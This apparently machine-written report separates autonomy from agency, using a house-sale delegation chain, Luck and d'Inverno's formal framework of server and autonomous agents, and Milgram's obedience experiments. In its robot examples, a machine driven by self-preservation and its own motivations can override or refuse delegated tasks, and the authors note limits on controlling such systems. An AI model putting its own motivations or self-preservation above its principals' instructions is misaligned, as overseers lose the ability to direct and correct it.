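# Autonomy and Agency: Setting One's Own Goals and Pursuing a Principal's

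## Acting for oneself and acting for someone else

In one long-standing usage, an entity is autonomous when it sets its own goals, and it is an agent when it pursues goals that another entity has delegated to it, within terms the two have agreed on. An entity here is anything that can have a goal or receive one from somebody else, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all use the words "autonomy" and "agency", often with different meanings.

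A woman decides to sell her house. She does not want to look for a buyer herself, so she asks a broker to sell it for her. The broker expects more people to visit if the advertisement has good pictures, so he asks a photographer to take some.

### Who does what in a house sale

The woman is the principal, and the broker is her agent, who acts on her behalf and answers to her. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, by the computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995), defines a goal as a state of affairs that something is to bring about in its environment. Here the goal is for the house to have a new owner.

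The photographs are a subgoal, wanted only because they help to sell the house. Whether something counts as a subgoal depends on whose goals one starts from. If the woman is selling in order to move nearer to her daughter, the sale is a subgoal for her, though it is the whole job for the broker. Decomposition means splitting a goal into parts that people can pursue or hand over separately. The broker decomposes the sale into setting a price, getting pictures, advertising, showing people round and negotiating.

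When the woman delegates the sale to the broker, she makes his work part of her own plan by asking him to take it on. When he agrees, he adopts her goal, meaning he now pursues it because she has it. He has his own reasons for agreeing, mainly the commission. Much of the trouble with delegation arises because an agent keeps its own goals when it takes on someone else's.

A contract sets the terms on which the broker works for the woman. American home sellers usually sign a listing agreement, which the law professor Tanya Monestier describes in *The Ultimate Seller's Guide to Real Estate Commissions* as a contract about what the agent will do and how much money is involved. Other contracts spell out much less. The broker and the photographer may settle theirs in a two-minute phone call and leave the rest to their shared understanding of a photographer's job.

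No contract settles every decision in advance, and the decisions left to the agent are the agent's discretion. The broker might choose the day the advertisement appears or the order in which he shows the rooms. Other choices stay with the seller. The National Association of Realtors, the American brokers' trade body, says that a listing agreement typically lays out the agreed methods of selling, and that the seller decides whether to offer compensation to the buyer's agent.

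The broker is a principal in relation to the photographer, so the same person can be an agent in one relationship and a principal in another. The California Department of Real Estate describes a similar chain, in which a principal authorizes a broker to carry out certain defined acts as the principal's agent. A salesperson who works under the broker is the broker's agent, and the broker is responsible for the salesperson.

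California law limits how far such a chain may grow without the principal's consent. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* lets an agent whose principal has not forbidden it delegate his powers in only four cases: the act is purely mechanical, the agent cannot lawfully do it but the other person can, local custom allows it, or the principal has specially authorized it. This limit matters more for a salesperson who deals with buyers than for a photographer. If the broker takes on a sub-agent without authority, the next section of the code, in Justia's *2007 California Civil Code Article 5. Delegation Of Agency* (2007), makes him alone the sub-agent's principal, and the woman has no connection with the sub-agent. Someone may therefore work towards her goal without legally being her agent.

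### Two meanings of "agent"

Merriam-Webster first defines *agent* as "one that acts or exerts power" and later as "one who is authorized to act for or in the place of another". The Medieval Latin *agens*, from *agere* (to drive or to do), already had both meanings. It could refer to a thing capable of producing an effect or to a person with authority to act for another.

In the first sense, everyone in the house sale is an agent, including the seller, and so is the whitening agent in the detergent she uses on the curtains. Only the broker and the photographer are agents in the second sense.

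Philosophers mostly start with acting in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. At its broadest, this includes anything that affects something else, so philosophers usually narrow agency to the performance of intentional actions. The woman signing the listing agreement meets this narrower definition because she acts on purpose and for a reason, while detergent does not. Here, "intentional agency" means this capacity to act on intentions.

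Luck and d'Inverno pointed out that two fellow computer scientists, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, had quoted the *Concise Oxford Dictionary*'s definition of an agent as something that exerts power or produces an effect, but had left out its second sense, "one who acts for another". They wanted to restore this sense, which they considered the important part, because in their view something is an agent by acting *for* someone or something, not merely by acting.

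There is a practical reason to side with them when discussing delegation. If everybody who acts is an agent, the word can't be used to distinguish the woman from her broker, and that is the distinction that matters when something goes wrong with the sale. In this report, "agent" therefore means an entity that pursues a goal for a principal, and "agency" means pursuing delegated goals within the principal's terms. Anything that merely acts is an "agent in the broad sense". A philosopher will find it odd that, under this definition, the woman whose decision started everything is the only person in the example who is not an agent.

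The legal definition is narrower still. California law defines an agent as someone who represents a principal "in dealings with third persons" (Justia, *2010 California Code Civil Code Article 1. Definition Of Agency*, 2010). The photographer probably falls outside that definition, because they don't negotiate with buyers or sign anything on anyone's behalf. In the wider sense used here, the photographer is still the broker's agent, because they pursue a goal that the broker delegated.

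### "Autonomy" and the source of a goal

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Greek writers applied the word to cities. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state was autonomous if it had the authority to enact its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. People did not widely think of autonomy as a property of persons until the European Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*.

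The idea of giving oneself laws extends easily to giving oneself goals. The woman set the goal of selling the house, so she is autonomous with respect to the sale. The broker is not, because she gave him that goal. In other matters he is as autonomous as she is: he decided to become a broker and to take her on as a client. One person can therefore be both autonomous and an agent, with respect to different goals, just as one person can be both a parent and a child.

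It is hard to say when a goal is somebody's own. If the woman is selling because she can no longer afford the mortgage, her circumstances leave her little choice, but no other person has set the goal for her. If she is selling to please her children, who want the house sold, she has adopted their goal, much as the broker adopted hers, though without a fee or a contract. But if her children persuade her that she would be happier in a flat, and she now wants to move for her own sake, most people would say that the goal has become hers, even though the idea came from them.

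Philosophers have tried to say what makes it hers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an account derived from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin as the most influential. On this account, a desire is truly a person's own when she endorses it on reflection. A smoker's desire for a cigarette fails this test if he wishes he did not have it. The woman's desire passes if, on reflection, she is content to have it. The main objection is that the children may have shaped her reflection as well as her desire, in which case her endorsement proves very little. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer to this objection.

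A rougher test is enough to tell the woman from her broker. The test is whether an entity has a goal because another entity has it or because of its own wants or preferences. Luck and d'Inverno make the same distinction between goals that an entity adopts from others and goals that it generates from its own motivations. This rougher test doesn't establish whether the wants behind a goal are authentic, so it settles less than philosophers generally hope to settle with the word "autonomy".

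### Goal, means, help and revocation

When people describe somebody as "working autonomously", they tend to conflate several questions: who set the goal, who chooses the means, how much help the worker needs, and who can stop the work. In the house sale these questions have different answers, and each answer can change while the others stay the same.

A principal can specify the means in more or less detail. The broker might tell the photographer to make the place look good, and leave the lens, the angles and the time of day open. Or he might send a list that gives the room, the corner and the hour for every picture. The broker sets the same goal in both cases, but the list leaves the photographer almost no discretion. The woman can limit the broker's discretion in the same way. If she fixes the price, writes the advertisement and sets the viewing hours, he still pursues her goal, but he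 carries out her plan instead of making his own.

Independence means not needing others' help, resources or intervention. A photographer with a camera and a car may need nobody's help to do the job. The woman needs a broker, a photographer and a buyer, so she is the person least able to reach the goal alone, although she is its only source. If autonomy meant independence, the photographer would be the most autonomous person in the story while working from somebody else's list of shots. That seems a good reason to distinguish the two.

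Calling off the work can mean giving up the goal or ending an agent's role in pursuing it. The woman can change her mind about selling, or she can dismiss the broker and go on trying to sell the house, by herself or through someone else. The broker can drop the photographer without affecting the sale. Retained authority is a principal's continuing power to instruct, overrule or dismiss an agent, and how much of it a principal has depends largely on the contract. The Estate Agents Authority's *Termination of agency*, guidance from the Hong Kong regulator, lists mutual agreement, the expiry of a fixed period and the occurrence of an event the parties specified beforehand among the ways an agency can end.

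The person who sets the goal is sometimes less free to end the arrangement than the person hired to pursue it. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Proposed Criteria for Evaluating Home Seller Contract Forms* (2024), brokers have the right to terminate their contracts with home sellers at any time, and sellers should have the same right without paying a fee. Because the document lists what a fair contract would contain, it shows that sellers cannot count on this right, but it does not measure how often they lack it. Even after dismissing a broker, a seller may still owe him money if he had shown the house and a sale follows after the contract ends. The Federation wants to limit this liability to 60 days.

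In practice, the four answers do affect one another. If the woman can dismiss the broker tomorrow at no cost, he will probably listen to her views on the advertisement, whatever the contract leaves to his discretion. If he is the only broker in town, her need for his help weakens her bargaining position on everything else. But either of them can resist these pressures or bargain them away. Knowing who set the goal is still not enough to establish who may choose the means or who may stop the work.

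### Authors who use the words differently

Much of the literature does not separate these questions. Luck and d'Inverno complained in 1995 that researchers in distributed AI, the study of systems in which several programs work on a problem together, used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) finds that researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, associate both concepts with a wide range of things, including the sense of being in control, material independence and identity. It concludes that it is not yet clear how compatible these understandings are.

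Careful authors also use "autonomy" in different senses. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, in a working paper updated in July 2026, use it for the capacity to perceive, decide, plan and learn without external control or intervention. On that definition, a driverless taxi has considerable autonomy in carrying out its task, even though the passenger picks the destination. The disagreement is over terminology, since in the terms adopted here the taxi has wide discretion and a good deal of independence, but no autonomy about where it is going. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, themselves observe that people mostly supply the goals of present AI systems, which are free to form subgoals and carry out plans, whereas humans also form and revise their end goals.

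In this report, "autonomy" means setting one's own goals, unless an author under discussion uses it differently. "Discretion" means freedom to choose the means, and "independence" means managing without help. When readers see "autonomous" elsewhere, such as in a product description or a research paper, they can usually tell which of these the writer meant by asking who chose the goal.

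## A coffee cup and a factory robot: goals given and goals generated

In 1995, Luck and d'Inverno presented a classification based on the difference between goals that an entity receives and goals that it generates. They presented it to researchers who build multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact, and applied it to a coffee cup and a factory robot. They later developed the classification into a framework called SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types), which Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003) summarise in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*.

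They define an agent as anything that serves a purpose, whether somebody else's or its own, which is a little broader than the sense used for the house sale. The woman selling her house is therefore an agent too, and an autonomous one, because the purpose is hers.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

The classification describes an entity using four sets: its attributes, actions, goals and motivations. Attributes are perceivable features, such as being white or made of china. Actions are things the entity can do that change its surroundings. Motivations are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate or adopt goals.

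Luck and d'Inverno wrote their definitions in Z, a language that software engineers use to specify programs in terms of sets. The definitions themselves need very little notation. With ∅ standing for the empty set, the version that Luck and d'Inverno (1998) give in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* comes to this:

- Entity: attributes ≠ ∅
- Object: an entity with actions ≠ ∅
- Agent: an object with goals ≠ ∅
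- Autonomous agent: an agent with motivations ≠ ∅

Each definition adds a condition to the one above it, so every autonomous agent is also an agent, an object and an entity. An object without goals is a "neutral object", and an agent without motivations is a "server agent".

A coffee cup can support things and hold liquid, so it is an object. When somebody fills it with coffee, it serves that person's purpose and becomes their agent for storing coffee. If they turn it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes their agent for holding the papers down. While it sits unused on a table, it is only an object. Luck and d'Inverno say only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one of its own.

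Like the cup, a robot without a power supply can do little more than prop things up or weigh them down. Connecting it to the mains lets it do more but does not make it an agent, because without a goal it can only move its arms at random. It becomes an agent when it has a goal, such as riveting a panel onto a hull. This goal may be explicit in its software or implicit in its design. The robot becomes autonomous if it also has motivations.

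| Case | Goals | Motivations | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup that nobody is using | none | none | neutral object |
| Cup holding someone's coffee | store the coffee | none | server agent |
| Robot without power | none | none | neutral object |
| Robot with power but no goal | none | none | neutral object |
| Robot with the goal of riveting a panel | rivet the panel | none | server agent |
| Robot that generates its own goals | fit tyres, recharge or pause | achievement, hunger, self-preservation | autonomous agent |

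The cup's goal belongs to its user, so two people can classify the same cup differently. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a half-full cup of tea on a café table. If the waiter thinks the customer is still drinking, he sees the cup as the customer's agent and leaves it alone, but if he thinks the customer has finished, he sees it as an object and clears it away.

### Why some entity must generate goals

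A server agent has a goal only because some other entity supplied it. The robot rivets panels because an engineer gave it that goal. The engineer may have taken the goal from a manager, and the manager from the factory's owner. If everybody took the goal from somebody else, the chain would go back forever and nothing would explain why anyone wants the panels riveted. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some entities must generate goals, and they reserve the word "autonomous" for these.

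d'Inverno and Luck, in *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework*, built this conclusion into the definition of an "engagement chain". Such a chain consists of a goal, the autonomous entity that generated it, and one or more server agents, each of which uses the next to reach the goal. No entity may appear in it twice.

If repeats were allowed, a chain could go round in a circle and have no beginning. For example, two friends might each go to a party only because each believes the other wants to go. Luck and d'Inverno could reply that the goal does have a source, because each friend is motivated by wanting to please the other. They do treat an autonomous entity's voluntary adoption of a goal as a form of goal generation. But by that reasoning, the engineer also generates the goal of riveting panels, since he adopts it for his salary, and we don't need to trace it back to the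 owner.

The regress argument shows that goals must start somewhere, but not how they start. A robot that picked its goals at random would end the regress just as well as one that had reasons for them. Luck and d'Inverno hold that goals come from motivations, which they describe as "non-derivative", meaning that an entity does not get them from any further goal or motivation.

Their example of a motivation is greed. They define a goal as a state of the environment that somebody could describe, such as a bank's money being in a robber's car. Greed does not describe any such state. It may lead to the goal of robbing a bank, if the person's other motivations permit, but it could also lead to the goal of getting a pay rise. The robber achieves his goal once the money is in the car, but he may be as greedy as before.

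Motivations also help explain why the same situation can produce different behaviour. An animal that has just eaten may ignore food that it would have run towards an hour earlier. The food has not changed, so Luck and d'Inverno attribute the difference to the animal's internal state.

A goal that someone first pursues as a means can become an end in itself. Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who observed that this sometimes happens because people lose track of why they adopted the goal. Someone who started saving to buy a house might keep saving long after giving up on the house.

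### A robot that stops work to recharge

Luck and d'Inverno represent a motivation as a triple (m, v, b), where m is the kind of motivation, v is its numerical strength, and b indicates whether that strength is fixed or variable.

The autonomous robot in their 1995 paper works on a car production line and has three motivations. They define "achievement" in terms of fitting tyres to cars, "hunger" in terms of maintaining power levels, and "self-preservation" in terms of avoiding breakdowns. They give no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. At the start of a shift, the robot has:

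- (achievement, 5, fixed)
- (hunger, 0, variable)
- (self-preservation, 0, variable)

Suppose each car uses 20 per cent of the battery, and hunger rises by 1 for every 10 per cent of charge lost. Self-preservation rises by 1 with each car as the motors warm up, and returns to 0 when they cool. The robot acts on its strongest motivation, following one of two rules that Luck and d'Inverno suggest.

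| Moment | Battery | Achievement | Hunger | Self-preservation | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0 | fit tyres |
| After first car | 80% | 5 | 2 | 1 | fit tyres |
| After second car | 60% | 5 | 4 | 2 | fit tyres |
| After third car | 40% | 5 | 6 | 3 | recharge |
| After a full recharge | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0 | fit tyres |

After the third car, hunger has overtaken achievement by 6 to 5, and the robot replaces the goal of fitting tyres with the goal of recharging, without anyone telling it to stop work. On a very hot day, self-preservation might rise by 3 with each car instead of 1. It would then reach 6 after the second car, when hunger was still at 4, and the robot would generate the goal of pausing until it had cooled down.

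To recharge fully, as in the last row, the robot must keep the goal of a full battery until the battery is full. Once the battery is back at 60 per cent, hunger is down to 4 and achievement is the stronger motivation again. If the robot followed its strongest motivation from minute to minute, it would leave the charger, fit tyres to one car and come straight back. The 1998 paper allows the robot to keep its goal, because a goal in that paper lasts until the entity that generated it explicitly destroys it.

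The other rule Luck and d'Inverno suggest is that a motivation must exceed a threshold before it leads to action. If the threshold were 4, hunger and achievement would both exceed it after the third car, and the robot would still need a way to choose between them.

None of this explains how the robot gets from hunger to the particular goal of recharging. Luck and d'Inverno admitted in 1995 that they had not addressed how motivations generate goals. In the 1998 paper they give each autonomous entity a stock of known goals and a function that scores any set of those goals by its effect on the entity's motivations, given the goals the entity already has. The entity adds the highest-scoring set to its current goals. It can also drop goals if that would serve its motivations better.

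"Generating" a goal therefore means selecting it from a stock. If the stock doesn't contain recharging, the robot will never generate that goal, however low its battery gets. The word "generating" suggests a much greater ability than this. People also usually choose from familiar goals, but they sometimes think of new ones.

The line between motivations and goals also seems less clear with the robot than it did with greed. "Keep the battery above half" fits the definition of a goal because it describes a state of the environment that anyone with a meter could check. The robot's hunger differs from its other goals in its role, since its strength rises and falls and it determines which other goals the robot takes on.

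### How a goal passes from one entity to another

In a 1998 paper, Luck and d'Inverno distinguish three ways an entity can take on another's goal, depending on what kind of entity the first one is. They illustrate these with two people, Anne and Bill, who share an office.

If nobody is using the cup in the office, Anne can pour her tea into it without consulting anyone. The cup was a neutral object, and she makes it a server agent by giving it her goal of storing tea. When she has finished with it, the cup becomes a neutral object again.

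The situation is different if Anne is already using the cup as a paperweight when Bill wants to drink tea from it. He has three options:

- He can share the cup, by adding his goal to Anne's. This would mean making tea in a cup that has to stay where it is, and then drinking from it without moving it. (Other pairs of goals go together better. The same cup can hold down papers and hold flowers, and if someone shuts the window and the papers no longer need a weight, it remains an agent for the flowers.)
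- He can ask Anne to release the cup.
- He can take it off the papers and fill it, which risks a quarrel with Anne.

In the first two kinds of adoption, the cup cannot refuse a goal. When Anne asks Bill to help her move a table, she has to persuade him, because he is autonomous and may refuse. In the formal version, he adopts her goal only if no other set of goals in his stock would serve his motivations better. He can also drop the goal later. If Anne upsets an arrangement he cares about, he may leave her to move the table herself.

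This condition fits the broker, who took on the seller's goal mainly for the commission. It explains less when there is no obvious reward. If Bill helps Anne out of kindness, Luck and d'Inverno can count kindness among his motivations, but they could also add a motivation to explain anything else he might do. Their specification includes the change in Bill's goals but not how Anne persuaded him.

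An autonomous entity can also serve a purpose without agreeing to it. Luck and d'Inverno imagine Anne knocking Bill out and laying him by the door to stop the draught. He now serves her goal as the cup did, although he has not adopted it. They call this "engagement" and reserve "cooperation" for cases where someone adopts the goal voluntarily. d'Inverno and Luck say that those who cooperate must be autonomous and at least potentially able to resist.

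An entity's autonomy therefore makes it harder to delegate tasks to it. A foreman can make a server robot fit tyres to one more car by giving it that goal. To get the autonomous robot to do the same when its battery is at 40 per cent, he would have to offer it something that outweighs its hunger.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe hold what they call the strong view, that autonomy is all or nothing because an entity either can generate its own goals or cannot. The weak view equates autonomy with independence. An entity is more autonomous if it needs less intervention from others, and an engineer can raise or lower its degree of autonomy.

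Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe a version of the weak view from the computer scientists Barber and Martin, who measure an entity's autonomy by its share in making decisions. An entity has complete autonomy if it decides alone and none if it only follows commands. The more entities decide together, the less autonomy each has. By this measure, a robot that makes every decision itself is fully autonomous even if it needs a person to plug it in. In the terms used for the house sale, a share in deciding how to reach a goal is closer to discretion, which the example of the client and the contractor shows more fully.

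A machine can be autonomous on one view and not on the other. A riveting robot that runs for a year without help is highly autonomous on the weak view. It is not autonomous at all on the strong view, because an engineer gave it its goal.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue that depending on others does not remove autonomy. In one of their examples, Michael cannot finish a research paper without co-authors and a computer, but the goal of writing it is still his. They also point out that an entity can generate the goal of letting someone else decide. People do this whenever they follow an expert's advice on a subject they know little about, because they expect to benefit.

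This is persuasive for everyday dependence. If needing other people removed autonomy, hardly anybody would be autonomous. It is less persuasive when the dependence is severe. A prisoner can generate the goal of going home, but his guards decide whether he goes. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe autonomy as freedom of will, including the ability to exercise that will, and the prisoner has very little of this ability. But their formal definition leaves it out and requires only that the entity has goals and motivations.

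The claim that autonomy is absolute is also weaker than it first appears, because it comes with a qualification in brackets that it ignores "possibilities of degrees of goal generation". Without that qualification, a robot with three motivations and a short list of goals belongs in the same class as a person who can take up painting or change careers, even though the robot seems to generate goals to a lesser degree.

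The framework differs in another way from the account of the house sale, in which a person could be autonomous about one goal and an agent for another. Luck and d'Inverno classify the entity as a whole and treat its autonomy as constant across contexts. The broker has motivations, so he is an autonomous agent even while selling somebody else's house. A buyer of robots can use this classification to identify which ones might refuse a task, but finding out who wanted the house sold requires looking at the individual goal.

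The disagreement with the weak view is less sharp in practice. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept independence as a useful approximation because engineers can measure and adjust it. They compare this to an employer who supervises a new employee closely and gives them more freedom as trust grows. Engineers who do the same with a program still have to work out how often to check on it and whether it should decide when to ask for help.

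### Whether a cup deserves to be called an agent

On this account almost anything can be an agent. Luck and d'Inverno's examples include a table that supports a computer, a knife that cuts a steak, and a rock that someone uses to hammer in tent pegs. In *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, they concede that the cup is a counter-intuitive example and that it is more natural to talk about robots. The paper also cites a warning by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge that "agent" will become meaningless if people apply it to everything.

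They defend the broad definition by pointing to the relationships it reveals. If Bill knows that the cup on the desk is serving Anne's purpose, he knows that taking it may cause trouble. The same would be true of a robot, so they see no reason to draw an arbitrary line between the two. This is a fair point about shared equipment, but Bill would learn the same thing from hearing that the cup is "in use". Most difficulties of delegation don't arise with a cup, because it cannot misunderstand an instruction or put its own interests first. If being an agent requires pursuing a goal for a principal, as in the house sale, the riveting robot arguably qualifies and the cup does not.

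*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent differently, as a system within an environment that senses that environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of ...", so as to affect what it senses in the future. The cup doesn't meet this definition because it senses nothing. An ordinary payroll program doesn't meet it either, because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again. A thermostat does, as Franklin and Graesser admit, because it senses the temperature and turns on the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next.

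Luck and d'Inverno say in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* that the phrase "its own agenda", from Franklin and Graesser's definition, reinforces their view that autonomous entities generate their own goals. The phrase gives that view less support than it seems to, because Franklin and Graesser explicitly count goals "designed in by some other agent" as part of a program's own agenda. By their standard, a riveting robot that sensed its surroundings and kept acting on them could be autonomous even if its goal came entirely from an engineer. *The Agent Landscape*, the opening chapter of a book by Luck and d'Inverno, is more critical of the definition and cites the objection that it leaves autonomy unexplained.

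### Motivations that a designer installs

The tyre-fitting robot did not choose its motivations either. An engineer defined achievement as fitting tyres rather than, say, painting doors, and set the strength of that motivation at 5. She also decided how quickly hunger would rise. Together, these choices mean the robot will go to the charger if it has less than half its battery left when it finishes a car.

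Apart from the overheating, she could have produced the same behaviour with a simple rule that makes the robot recharge fully if its battery is below 50 per cent after a car. It is unclear how Luck and d'Inverno should classify this robot. They allow a goal to be implicit in a robot's design. If a motivation can be implicit too, the rule amounts to hunger and the robot is autonomous, which makes autonomy nearly as easy to attain as agenthood. If a motivation has to be explicit, two robots that behave identically can differ in autonomy because their programmers wrote the code differently.

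Luck and d'Inverno have an answer to the worry about designers. On the strong view, they say, nobody can control an autonomous entity's autonomy from outside, by definition, but a designer can still give it motivations that constrain and guide its behaviour from within, so that "control is on-board". The robot senses how hot the factory is and how much charge its battery has left, and changes its goals accordingly. The engineer does not have to know these things or be present. This distinguishes the robot from a machine steered by remote control, and it explains why a designer might want to install motivations instead of a list of tasks.

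But the objection was about where the control came from, which this answer doesn't address because it concerns only where control operates. The 1998 paper opens with the roboticist Luc Steels's point that most robots are automatic but not autonomous because they are not independent of their designers' control. Luck and d'Inverno build on this and argue that a system must have motivations to be independent. If the designer wrote the motivations and supplied the list of goals, it is unclear how much independence the robot has gained.

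Like the robot, people do not choose their basic motivations. Nobody decides to feel hunger, and if a drive had to originate with its owner to count as the owner's, no human would be autonomous. An outside origin therefore does not by itself disqualify a motivation. But hunger in a person still differs from achievement in the robot, because hunger evolved without anyone intending it to serve a purpose, whereas the engineer installed the achievement motivation to get tyres onto the factory's cars.

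The rough test from the house sale was whether an entity has a goal because another entity has it or because of its own wants. For the robot, the result depends on how far back one looks. It fits tyres because of its own motivation, and it has this motivation because people wanted tyres fitted. Luck and d'Inverno's definition depends only on the first step back, so the robot counts as autonomous. People can also instil desires in one another for their own purposes, which matters in the case of people under orders. Some would say that the origin of a goal does not matter at all, a view that comes up again with the personal AI assistant.

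Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe do not recommend building such robots for every purpose. They warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of a tank or a missile, and note that many problems don't require it. Because installed motivations may not always be enough to control an autonomous system, they suggest that future research give users more ways to intervene, perhaps by coercing the system into certain decisions, or by some computational equivalent of drugs or hypnosis.

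## People under orders: Milgram's obedience experiments

The autonomous robot in the car factory could refuse a task when it had a more important goal. People can refuse for many more reasons, including moral ones. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram, then at Yale University, measured how far people would follow orders to hurt a stranger before they refused.

### The baseline experiment

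Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes recruiting 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, supposedly for research on memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

At the laboratory the volunteer met a stern experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered man of 47 who seemed to be another volunteer. The experimenter was really a biology teacher, and the other man was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer always got that role.

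The volunteer watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair and attach an electrode to his wrist. Then the volunteer went into the next room and sat down at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner never received a shock, but the volunteer got a real sample of 45 volts, which helped convince him that the machine was real.

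The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock one switch higher than the last, and the learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

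If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four phrases to use in order: "Please continue" (or "Please go on"), "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended, and the experimenter had no way to punish him.

Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict the results, and on average they expected about one person in a hundred to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 (65 per cent) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, and nine between 315 and 375.

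Many participants found the experiment very distressing. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. One observer watched a confident businessman come close to collapse within 20 minutes. He pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but he went on to the end.

### Orders by telephone, and other variations

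In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reports a long series of variations on the experiment. In a new baseline, the learner mentioned a heart condition beforehand and demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Again, 26 of 40 people went to 450 volts.

When the experimenter left the room after his first instructions and gave the rest of his orders by telephone, only nine people obeyed to the end. Several gave weaker shocks than he had ordered, and some of them assured him that they were raising the voltage. When someone refused over the telephone, the experimenter could often get them to carry on by coming back into the room.

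To check whether the orders made the difference, Milgram let another group choose the level of every shock. Of 40 teachers, 38 never went above 150 volts, and 28 never went above 75 volts, the level at which the learner first grunted. So the volunteers generally took the goal of hurting someone from the experimenter rather than arriving with it.

Some obedient volunteers had defended themselves by saying that the learner had agreed to take part and had to honour his side of the contract. Milgram tested this argument by having the learner say, before he signed the release form, that he would take part only if they let him out when he asked. The experimenter grunted his assent and later ignored the condition. Sixteen of 40 people went to the end, compared with 20 in a similar group without the condition, and Milgram thought the difference could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of those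 who refused mentioned the broken promise. The others had heard the same promise, but many left it to the experimenter to decide whether to keep it.

Obedience was highest when someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only did supporting tasks, with 37 of 40 staying to the end. The rate changes so much with the circumstances that the famous 65 per cent does not describe people in general. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in an open textbook, cites a meta-analysis that puts the average across all of Milgram's conditions at about 43 per cent.

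### The agentic state

In 1963 Milgram explained his results with a list of ordinary reasons. Yale had a good reputation, the research seemed worthwhile, the learner had volunteered, and the teacher had promised to help and had little time to think. By 1974 he had a more ambitious theory.

Milgram starts with an imaginary machine that lives alone and acts only on its own needs. If several such machines share a territory, each needs an inhibitor to stop it from destroying the others. In people, he says, this inhibitor is conscience. Machines that work together under a leader can achieve more, but only if each gives up some control over itself. He compares them to five tramcars whose brakes limit them to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 miles an hour. If the cars run as one train and each keeps its own limit, the train can go no faster than 10 miles an hour.

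An inhibitor would also cause problems if it blocked the leader's instructions. A machine that can operate alone or in a group therefore needs two modes, and in the group mode it does not check instructions against its inhibitor. Milgram thinks humans evolved a similar capacity because organised groups survived better.

He calls the human version of the group mode the "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out somebody else's wishes. Its opposite is autonomy, in which a person sees himself as acting on his own. Both terms describe how a person sees himself. In the house sale, whether someone is an agent depends instead on whose goal he is pursuing, so a broker who forgot that he was working for somebody else would still be the seller's agent.

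According to Milgram, people enter the agentic state when they recognise a legitimate authority and come within its domain, usually by choice. They then pay more attention to the authority than to the victim, and accept its view of the situation. Most importantly, they feel responsible *to* the authority but not *for* what it tells them to do. A volunteer whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi protested at 180 volts that he was not going to kill the man, and asked who would take responsibility. When the experimenter said he would, Prozi continued, and eventually reached 450 volts.

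The argument from machines establishes less than Milgram wants. Coordination requires people to follow some instructions they disagree with, but it doesn't require them to stop judging instructions altogether. A sailor can steer the course the captain sets and still refuse to throw a passenger overboard. The theory also risks being circular if the only evidence that someone was in the agentic state is that he obeyed.

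Milgram did collect some separate evidence by asking people afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) acknowledge in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, reply that people may have felt less responsible while pressing the switches. That may be true, but then these ratings can't support the theory either.

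### Commitment to the science, or fear of a scene

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that the volunteers continued because they believed in the research. On this account, which they call "engaged followership", volunteers help willingly because they identify with science and with the experimenter as its representative. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* supports the general idea with their BBC Prison Study, which randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men did not automatically conform to these roles. They acted as members of a group only as far as they identified with it, and the prisoners who identified with their group successfully challenged the guards.

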